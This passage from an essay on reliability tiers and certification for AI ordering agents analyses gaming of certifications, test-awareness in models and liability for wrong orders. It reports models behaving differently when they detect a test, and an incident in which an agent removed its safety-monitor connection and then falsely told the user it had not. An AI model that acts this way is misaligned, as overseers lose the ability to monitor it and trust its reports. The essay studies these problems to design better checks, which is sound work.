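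If a new name is free, the cheat can take the 2 points, come back as a stranger and do it again. The other players can stop this by treating newcomers badly until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can produce much more cooperation than this one. Trusting every newcomer until they misbehave would be better for everybody, but it gives people a reason to misbehave and start again under a new name.

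This is a strong argument for making provisional status the default. Suppose a manufacturer could gain €1,920 by refusing to pay for an order of bearings and returning under a new name. If the extra checks on provisional agents cost the manufacturer €5 an order for the first 500 orders, starting again would cost €2,500, more than it gained. If provisional status lasted only 300 orders, starting again would cost €1,500 and the scheme would be profitable.

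Honest newcomers have to pay the €2,500 too. Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to avoid this. One is an entry fee, which would let other participants trust newcomers immediately but would keep out those who expect to gain little, such as a small workshop that buys bearings twice a year. The other is to give each participant a single identifier that they can never replace. The identifier need not reveal who they are.

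A domain name is a poor identifier for an agent because anyone can buy another for a few euros. A company's registration number is better, though a determined cheat can set up another company. eBay has run into the same problem. It made feedback follow users who changed their names, but they could still register again with a new email address.

The model doesn't fit unreliable agents perfectly, because its players choose to cheat, whereas an agent that misreads part numbers will do so whatever happens to its reputation. But the agent's owner does choose whether to fix or rename it. If the clerk treats every unknown agent as provisional, the owner loses nothing by displaying the word "provisional".

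### When a false claim pays

Default provisional status removes the reason to hide a poor mark but makes a false good one more valuable. A false claim doesn't pay if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the higher tier.

Suppose a better tier would save the manufacturer €3 an order on 2,000 orders a year, or €6,000. If the manufacturer has a 5% chance of getting caught lying about its tier, the penalty has to exceed €120,000 to deter it. If the chance is 50%, a penalty above €12,000 is enough. A small firm might not be able to pay €120,000, so more frequent checks would usually work better than very large fines. Taking the tier away for two years would cost the manufacturer €12,000 in lost savings, which deters a lie only if the manufacturer is more likely than not to get caught.

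#### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software signed up at each site with a single-use email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed downloads on test machines to look for spyware.

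By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less because of its seal. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

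TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants didn't earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both accounts could be true. SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board included Edelman, looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules were mainly about disclosing what a site did with personal data. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without losing the seal. But visitors seem to have read the seal as a sign of general good behaviour. A clerk could make the same mistake with a badge that covers only an agent's security.

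A site had very little chance of losing the seal, since TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none of them required a member to change anything. It relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves, and it earned up to $7,999 a year from each member, so turning a site away cost it money.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, alleged that TRUSTe also skipped promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The final order barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015). According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, advocacy groups called the $200,000 payment "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC replied that the payment was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it skipped.

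That comes to less than $200 for each missed review. If TRUSTe earned at least that much from those reviews, the payment could deter a certifier only if getting caught was certain, and the problem went on for about seven years. Damage to TRUSTe's reputation may have been a bigger penalty than the payment.

BBBOnLine, which ran a competing privacy seal, examined applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe did, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy. That is too few to show that the seal made much difference, but it clearly didn't have TRUSTe's problem. But the programme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones. An assessor of AI agents could face the same choice between testing a few hundred customers carefully and testing thousands quickly.

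#### Hygiene grades that inspectors award

Since 1998, county inspectors in Los Angeles have graded restaurants on hygiene, and each restaurant's letter grade goes in its window. A restaurant would have to forge a card or fool an inspector to get a better grade than it deserved. Economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that after the county introduced the grades, customers paid attention to them, inspection scores rose, and 20% fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning.

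The last finding probably doesn't hold up, though it influenced cities around the world. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway. They also found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

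In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still found a clear fall compared with central and northern California, but conceded that the fall relative to the rest of Southern California wasn't significant. The southern comparison is more convincing because the outbreak affected the whole region.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and customers, so the grades may have raised scores without making fewer people ill. They also cite earlier work that found inspectors in New York varied so much that the grades there were unreliable. For ordering agents, an assessor should check whether suppliers report fewer wrong orders as tiers improve. If they don't, owners may have learned to pass the test without making their agents more reliable.

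#### An Energy Star for a petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, the US label that NTIA cites as a model for certifying AI, once had very weak checks. In 2009 and 2010 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up four fake companies and submitted 20 products that didn't exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reported that 15 won the label, two didn't, and three had received no decision when the investigation ended.

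One of the products that received a label was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. A computer monitor got its label within 30 minutes. Real businesses asked to buy products from two of the fake companies.

The programme mostly accepted whatever energy figures manufacturers sent in, and required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. In two of those cases the check worked because Energy Star insisted on using a firm it had chosen. In another, the investigators avoided the requirement by declaring that their product met a safety standard.

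Officials said they also relied on tests of products already in shops and on companies to report their rivals. GAO didn't examine those checks, so the audit shows how easily a cheat could get the label, but not how long they could have kept it. Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme revamped its certification afterwards.

### How owners could game an agent's tier

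All three programmes covered things that change little in the day after an inspection. But an AI agent's owner can put it through a test hundreds of times, change it overnight, and run it on a rented model that may be able to detect when it is being tested.

#### Publishing only the best result

Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard on which people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

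An owner who tests that many versions can get a much better score by luck alone. An agent that gets 2% of its orders wrong will make about six mistakes in a 300-order test. If the owner tests 27 equally good versions and the results are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version makes two mistakes or fewer. The owner could then advertise a failure rate below 0.7% for an agent whose true rate is 2%.

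Practice on similar questions helps too. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained on a mix containing 70% Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% with no Arena data. The agent's owner could similarly tune it on the assessor's simulated suppliers, so the assessor needs to test it with orders the owner has never seen.

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and tested its own private versions for the study. This gives them an interest in the result, but it doesn't affect the statistical problem.

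#### Choosing the assessor and the scope

In 2025, the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. It has more than 50 requirements, with annual audits and quarterly technical retests. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser treats the certificate as useful evidence but worries that the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers and also chooses the auditor. Auditors who want repeat business may then compete by making their audits quick and easy.

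AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if they certified bad agents. That financial risk is a better safeguard than TRUSTe had, but it protects the clerk only if the policy covers her employer's losses. If it covers only the manufacturer's own losses, AIUC has little financial reason to care whether a supplier ships 4,000 bearings to a factory that needed 400.

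#### Badges already on sale

Some sellers ask for much less evidence. AATCS's *The SOC 2 for AI Agents* offers a Bronze badge for $3,000 to $5,000, with a two-week turnaround. (SOC 2 is a well-known audit of how companies protect customers' data.) The owner fills in a questionnaire about the agent, and an auditor spot-checks the answers. The agent also goes through an automated security scan, a set of tests on personal data, and three tests of whether it can do what its owner claims.

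Three tests are very weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. The grading rules are also inconsistent. An agent can get Bronze with a score of 2 out of 5 in one area, but on the seller's own scale a 2 means significant gaps that the owner must fix before certification. The more expensive Silver and Gold audits may be considerably stronger evidence, since they include a full set of capability tests and an independent attempt to break the agent.

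Another scheme, *Certification Tier Specification* (2026), has five tiers and awards "Certified" for a score of at least 35 out of 100. Most of its requirements concern management, such as a named owner and a written plan for incidents. Its top tier, "Elite", requires a record of at least one real incident that the owner contained. That rule may reward owners who have practice handling problems, but it also gives owners a reason to want a small, harmless incident.

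A clerk who sees "Bronze" or "Certified" beside an agent's name is unlikely to look any of this up. Neither word comes with a failure rate, so she can't use it to decide how carefully to check an order for bearings.

#### Models that recognise a test

GAO's report mentions that some manufacturers may have used computer controls to manipulate energy test results. A language model could cause a similar problem, even if its owner is honest, by behaving differently when it detects that a request is part of a test.

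Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the big American developers did better than its predecessors. All 12 models are older than today's best.

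A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

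A model that detects signs of a test might act more carefully than usual and earn a tier it doesn't deserve. It might also act less carefully, because mistakes in a test do no real harm.

Ordering agents are easier to test realistically than most, because the assessor can build tests from real stock records and suppliers' emails. The assessor should also check a sample of the agent's real orders. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of its test orders wrong but 2% of its real ones. In 300 real orders, it has about an 85% chance of making four or more mistakes, while an agent that really gets 0.5% wrong has about a 7% chance. Four or more mistakes would therefore be a good reason to investigate. The agent may have recognized when it was being tested, or the tests may have been unrealistic.

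Another possible remedy is to adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. An assessor would need access to the model's internals, which the pump manufacturer couldn't provide because it rents its model.

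#### Asking the agent

Asking an agent whether it is still the tested version and still has all its safeguards isn't good enough, though it would be much easier. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that, while migrating a program, removed the program's connection to a safety monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in a second incident, an agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it had misapplied an earlier instruction not to send messages.

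OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The clerk can learn from the case without one, because an agent's false statement about its safeguards is equally dangerous to her whether it comes from a misunderstanding or an attempt to deceive. An assessor should get information about safeguards from logs and permissions that the agent can't change.

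### Keeping a beginner's badge on purpose

Owners can also gain from a mark that is too low. In the trip-planning experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, people were happier with an assistant when they expected little of it. An airline might therefore keep the word "beta" on its complaints agent for years, so that customers forgive the agent's mistakes. The pump manufacturer might use a provisional badge as an excuse, arguing that the clerk should have checked the order.

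An owner can also have a seemingly honest reason to withhold a good result. Jin and colleagues mention a theory that companies sometimes withhold good news because, once they had published it, they would find it hard to explain their silence when the news was worse. For example, an owner whose agent had a failure rate of 0.5% this month may prefer never to start publishing if the developer is releasing a new model next month that could make the agent less reliable.

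Restrictions are the best protection against owners keeping an agent provisional for too long, because each extra month also extends the limits on what the agent can do. Without restrictions, a label can last for years, as Gmail's "beta" did. Provisional status should also expire. Under the *Certification Tier Specification*, an agent that is still "In Progress" after twelve months without improvement is removed from the registry. The scheme is too new to know whether its operators will enforce this rule. An ordering agent should lose permission to order on its own when its provisional status expires, since an owner who wanted to escape scrutiny might be glad to leave a registry.

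### Which remedies people have tried

| Form of gaming | Remedy | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving off a poor mark | Someone other than the owner displays it | Yes. Yelp did it for restaurants, and fewer people planned to buy from the worst |
| Restarting a bad agent under a new name | Provisional status by default, an entry fee or a permanent identifier | Partly. eBay linked feedback to renamed accounts, but users could register again |
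| Reporting false results | The assessor checks before it awards the mark | Yes. BBBOnLine's seal avoided TRUSTe's problem but stayed small |
| Publishing only the best of many tests | Every result stays public, with a limit on attempts | Singh and colleagues propose it for Chatbot Arena |
| Choosing an easy assessor | The programme chooses the assessor | Yes. It worked in two of GAO's Energy Star cases |
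| Certifying carelessly | Fines, or insurance losses that fall on the certifier | Yes, but the payment by TRUSTe was small and AIUC's insurance is new |
| Behaving differently in a test | Realistic tests, checks on real orders, or changes inside the model | Researchers have changed models' behaviour in experiments |
| False statements by the agent | Logs and limits that the agent can't change | OpenAI is trying to make its monitoring harder to disable |
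| Staying a beginner on purpose | Restrictions and an expiry date | Yes. Provisional certificates for US aircraft have both |

For ordering agents, the first change should probably be to stop owners from choosing their assessor. The manufacturer could pay a fixed fee to the programme, which would then pick an assessor at random and pay it the same amount whether the agent passed or failed. The assessor would have no reason to please the manufacturer, and the manufacturer couldn't shop around after a bad result. The programme would still need a reason to drop careless assessors. It would have one if it had to compensate suppliers for mistakes that a proper test should have caught.

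## Who bears the cost of a mark

Even when careful assessors make a mark accurate, it can harm the wrong people. A clerk may get the blame for a bad order because a badge had warned her about the agent, a new developer may lose customers, and someone who can afford only a cheap agent may get worse terms. The fullest public debate so far about who should bear such harms is over whether self-driving cars should carry labels.

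### The argument over self-driving cars

Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who led a research project on how to govern self-driving cars, argues that people care who or what controls a vehicle, not only how it moves. *Debate worth having*, an article from the digital-map company HERE, quotes his example of a pedestrian crossing, where people make eye contact with drivers and drivers wave them across. A pedestrian who doesn't know that a car has no driver may keep waiting for the driver to wave.

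Stilgoe's other concern is that companies test unfinished cars among people who never volunteered. In European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019), he said the cars were still learning to drive and were "creating risks in public". He also said American companies were deciding for themselves how much risk was acceptable, and he wanted policymakers to take control of these experiments. According to HERE, some supporters of labels go further and say that people near a test should be able to consent to it.

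A label can't do that by itself. A patient in a drug trial hears about the risks beforehand and can refuse without losing ordinary treatment. A pedestrian who notices a label is already near the car and can refuse only by leaving the street. The clerk at the bearing distributor would be closer to giving real consent if she could ask for a person at the pump factory to place the order instead. If her only alternative is to lose the customer, the badge informs her but doesn't give her a choice.

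Developers have several arguments against labels. One is that people will get confused or take advantage of the cars. Volvo decided in 2016 to leave its trial cars unmarked for this reason. Its engineer Erik Coelingh expected people to brake hard in front of marked cars, according to IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*. (Experiments since then have given conflicting results.)

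Labels could also distort the test data. If people keep their distance from a marked car, its developer doesn't learn how it handles ordinary traffic. Similarly, if clerks correct most of a provisional ordering agent's mistakes, few wrong deliveries go out and the agent looks more reliable than it is. An assessor should therefore count the mistakes before anyone corrects them.

Coelingh also said it would be scientifically interesting to mark some cars and not others. A similar trial with ordering agents would directly show the effect of a badge. The clerks who got unmarked orders would be in the experiment too, so their employer should tell them about it in advance, even if it doesn't say which orders are unmarked.

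A label may also become misleading as the technology improves. People who learn to avoid clumsy early self-driving cars may keep avoiding later ones that drive better than humans. A reliability tier is less prone to this problem than a plain "self-driving" label, because it expires and the owner can earn a higher one.

Regulators have started to favour labels but hesitate to require them. Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US road-safety regulator proposed a standard for cyan lamps on self-driving vehicles, to help police and other road users recognise them. The lamps would be optional. Potter points out in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless car without them would still be legal, so a pedestrian couldn't assume that an unlit car had a human driver.

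Work on a United Nations rule shows the same hesitation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a technical draft from June 2026 made front and rear lamps mandatory. A September draft, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), sets requirements for the lamps only if a vehicle has them, and tentatively allows for a ban.

### What people say they want

*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 4,860 people in the UK, conducted in late 2021 for Stilgoe's project. It found that 86% agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself, though HERE gives the figure as 87%, with 4% against. In a similar American survey, 78% agreed.

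Experts were divided. Tennant and colleagues put the same statement to 80 people with a professional or personal interest in the technology, and 46% agreed. HERE reports that almost a third were against. (The report on the UK survey says in one place that 61% of the experts rejected the idea, which can't be right if 46% agreed.) The sample was small and informal. Fewer than half of the experts were developing the technology, and 32 of the 80 came from Reddit forums.

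People can agree with a survey statement without giving anything up. The question didn't include any price or drawback of labels, and the same people supported nearly every other request for openness. For example, 91% wanted companies to be able to explain what their vehicles did. Few had ever met a self-driving car. In HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, a researcher on another survey also said that people were imagining something they hadn't experienced. Respondents to the labels question were also judging labels on other people's vehicles. New Jersey parents were much less keen on decals when the beginner driver was their own child.

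The survey is still good evidence that people feel entitled to know what they are dealing with. They wanted to know even though many expected human drivers to take advantage of cautious self-driving cars. But the survey supports disclosing that an agent is an AI more than disclosing its reliability tier, since the statement was about whether a machine is driving, not how well it drives.

Another answer suggests that a tier wouldn't satisfy many of them. When asked how safe self-driving vehicles should be, 61% chose either "much safer than the safest human driver" or "never causing a serious collision". A car with a "provisional" sign would probably not meet that standard, and these people seem to want it to meet the standard before it drives on their street.

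### Whether a warning moves the blame to the clerk

Suppose the clerk ships 4,000 bearings to a factory that needed 400. The email carried a "provisional" badge, and the manufacturer says she should have checked. HERE lists a similar worry that a label on a car could imply that other drivers are responsible for avoiding a crash.

The law on warnings developed for other products and activities, so its application to a reliability badge is uncertain. It also varies by country.

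The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to its preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive wouldn't help the distributor, because it compensates people rather than companies, and mainly for injuries and damage to private property.

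In England, the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the same standard as a competent one in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), even though the man she injured was teaching her and knew she was a beginner. It halved his damages because he shared control of the car. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't use a notice to escape liability for negligence that kills or injures someone. For other losses the notice must be reasonable, and a person who knows about it hasn't necessarily accepted the risk.

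Rules differ between US states, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* says that warnings don't replace a reasonably safe design. An earlier version, from 1965, let sellers assume that people would read and follow a warning.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, though a "provisional" badge on the chatbot might have given them a reason to do so.

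These rules suggest that a badge would rarely clear the owner of all liability but could reduce what the other side recovers. For a wrong parts order, contract law probably matters more than these rules. In the 1939 English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound when both sides had been discussing prices per piece. The court didn't let the buyer enforce the bargain, because he must have realised it was a mistake. If the ordering agent confused boxes with pieces, the manufacturer could make the same argument, and the badge would make it harder for the clerk to say she hadn't noticed.

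Some legal scholars see agreement as a fair way to divide responsibility. In *Legal issues in automated vehicles*, Pattinson, Chen and Basu consider whether the driver of a partly automated car could consent to share responsibility after learning about the risks. But that driver chose the car and benefits from it, while the clerk neither chose the agent nor benefits from it. The clerk also doesn't agree to a badge's terms just by receiving an email that carries the badge.

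There is also a practical objection to blaming her. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) contrasts blaming individual road users with a "systems" view, in which poor design makes some errors likely. If the distributor expects the clerk to process an order every minute, a badge that tells her to check each one carefully gives her a duty she has no time to carry out. Her manager may still blame her, whatever a court would decide.

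The clerk's risk of blame is smallest with no mark, since nobody can accuse her of ignoring one. Among designs with marks, marking only validated agents is safest for her, because it contains no warning and gives her a positive claim to rely on. If a scheme does mark beginners, the badge should specify a check, such as "confirm any order above 1,000 pieces", so that a clerk who had done it could show she had done her part.

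### Whether marks keep newcomers out

A new developer has to pay for tests before it has many customers. Suppose an independent assessment of an ordering agent costs €12,000. A developer with 1,000 factories as customers can recover this by charging each one €12, while a developer with 20 would have to charge €600. Each factory would also need tests of its own set-up, but those would cost about the same whichever developer it chose.

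A visible low tier makes this worse. If large orders from provisional agents have to wait for a phone call, factories will prefer established agents, and newcomers will get fewer of the real orders they need to earn a better tier.

Newcomers may also suffer more when something goes wrong. In the UK survey, 82% of the people who answered questions about collisions wanted a self-driving vehicle kept off the road until investigators had finished, and 69% wanted a regulator to have the power to ban every vehicle of the same type. Tennant and colleagues conclude that, as newcomers, the vehicles are "not given the benefit of the doubt". A large company could survive such a suspension by selling its other products, but a start-up with a single agent might not.

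The reply is that people distrust unknown agents even without a mark, with good reason if a bad agent can come back under a new name. A clerk with no other information will trust the brand she has heard of. If a newcomer can earn a tier overnight by getting 300 varied test orders right, it can give her better evidence of its reliability than a famous name would.

I find this reply convincing only for schemes that reward results.

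A rule that kept every agent in the lowest tier for its first year of service would protect established firms, no matter how good a newcomer was.

Marking only provisional agents is the worst design for newcomers, because every new agent would carry a warning while untested older agents would not. Marking only validated agents is better while few have applied, because a newcomer then looks like most of its competitors. Once most established agents have the mark, lacking it becomes a kind of low tier, and a full scale that lets newcomers climb quickly would be fairer. The programme could also charge by the number of orders an agent handles, so that large developers pay most of the cost of testing.

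### People who can afford only a cheap agent

Suppose an airline owes two passengers €250 each for a cancelled flight. One uses a free, low-tier agent to claim the money, and the other pays for a top-tier agent. The airline could pay the second passenger at once and offer the first €100, expecting the weaker agent to accept. If half of low-tier agents accepted, the low tier would cost their users an average of €75 per claim, even though it doesn't affect what the airline owes.

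Nobody seems to have measured this effect for reliability tiers. The 18% bargaining penalty for people labelled "AI" suggests it could be real, though a low tier might add nothing to the AI label's effect. People already expect new technology to favour the better-off. In the UK survey, only 13% thought poorer people would gain more than richer people from self-driving vehicles, and 50% disagreed. Ricci and colleagues note that fairness between groups isn't the main focus of the debate about these vehicles.

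If an agent makes more mistakes, the distributor has to spend more time checking its orders and may fairly charge for that time. But the airline has no similar reason to pay less than it owes. A sensible rule would let companies use a low tier to add checks but not to reduce what they pay. Regulators could enforce this rule by comparing settlements for similar claims across tiers.

This harm is smallest with no mark, although an airline might still recognise a free AI agent by its address or writing style. A full scale of reliability tiers is the riskiest design because it ranks every customer's agent. A single "validated" mark that cheap agents can earn would do less harm, particularly if the company's software used it only to decide which claims to check.

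### Duties on the owner instead

All these burdens arise because a mark leaves other people to respond to an agent's weaknesses. The law could instead make the agent's owner or developer responsible for preventing harm or paying for it.

Vehicle regulation already places some of this burden on manufacturers and insurers. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems are acceptably safe (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires a self-driving car's insurer to compensate people the car injures while driving itself, so an injured cyclist doesn't need to have read a label or to work out which software failed. The insurer can then recover the money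 from whoever was at fault.

A refund duty could do something similar for the distributor. If the agent gets 2% of its 2,000 orders a year wrong and each mistake costs the distributor €100, the manufacturer would owe the distributor €4,000 a year. Cutting the failure rate to 0.5% would save the manufacturer €3,000 a year, which gives it a direct reason to improve the agent whether or not the clerk notices a badge.

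But full refunds would give the clerk less reason to check. She could suspect a mistake, ship all 4,000 bearings anyway, and let the manufacturer pay for the return. The refund should therefore depend on reasonable care. For example, the distributor could lose it if the clerk skipped a confirmation prompt in her own system.

A small manufacturer might not be able to pay for a very large mistake, such as an erroneous order for 40,000 bearings at €4.80 each, which comes to €192,000. Compulsory insurance would help, but the insurer would want to know how reliable the agent was before setting a price. It could use the reliability tier for this, and it has more time and expertise to study the tier than the clerk does. Newcomers without a record would probably pay higher premiums, so they would still be at a disadvantage. For free consumer agents, the developer should buy the insurance, because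 the passenger claiming €250 is unlikely to.

The cheapest duty is to provide a human contact who answers promptly and has the authority to correct an order. Without one, the clerk can't confirm anything, even if the agent carries a clear badge indicating that she should. A factory can usually name its buyer as the contact. A private person with a cheap agent can be their own contact, as long as the company is required to let them take over from the agent without losing their place in the queue.

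These duties would probably protect counterparts better than a badge against ordinary financial losses, but they work less well for harm that money can't easily repair. If the distributor sends its last 4,000 bearings to the wrong factory, a hospital that needs 40 of them for its ventilation system may have to wait a week, and a refund to the distributor won't help the patients. In such cases, information that prompts the clerk to check before the lorry leaves is more useful. She also can't claim a refund from an owner she can't find, so every agent would at least have to show who is responsible for it.
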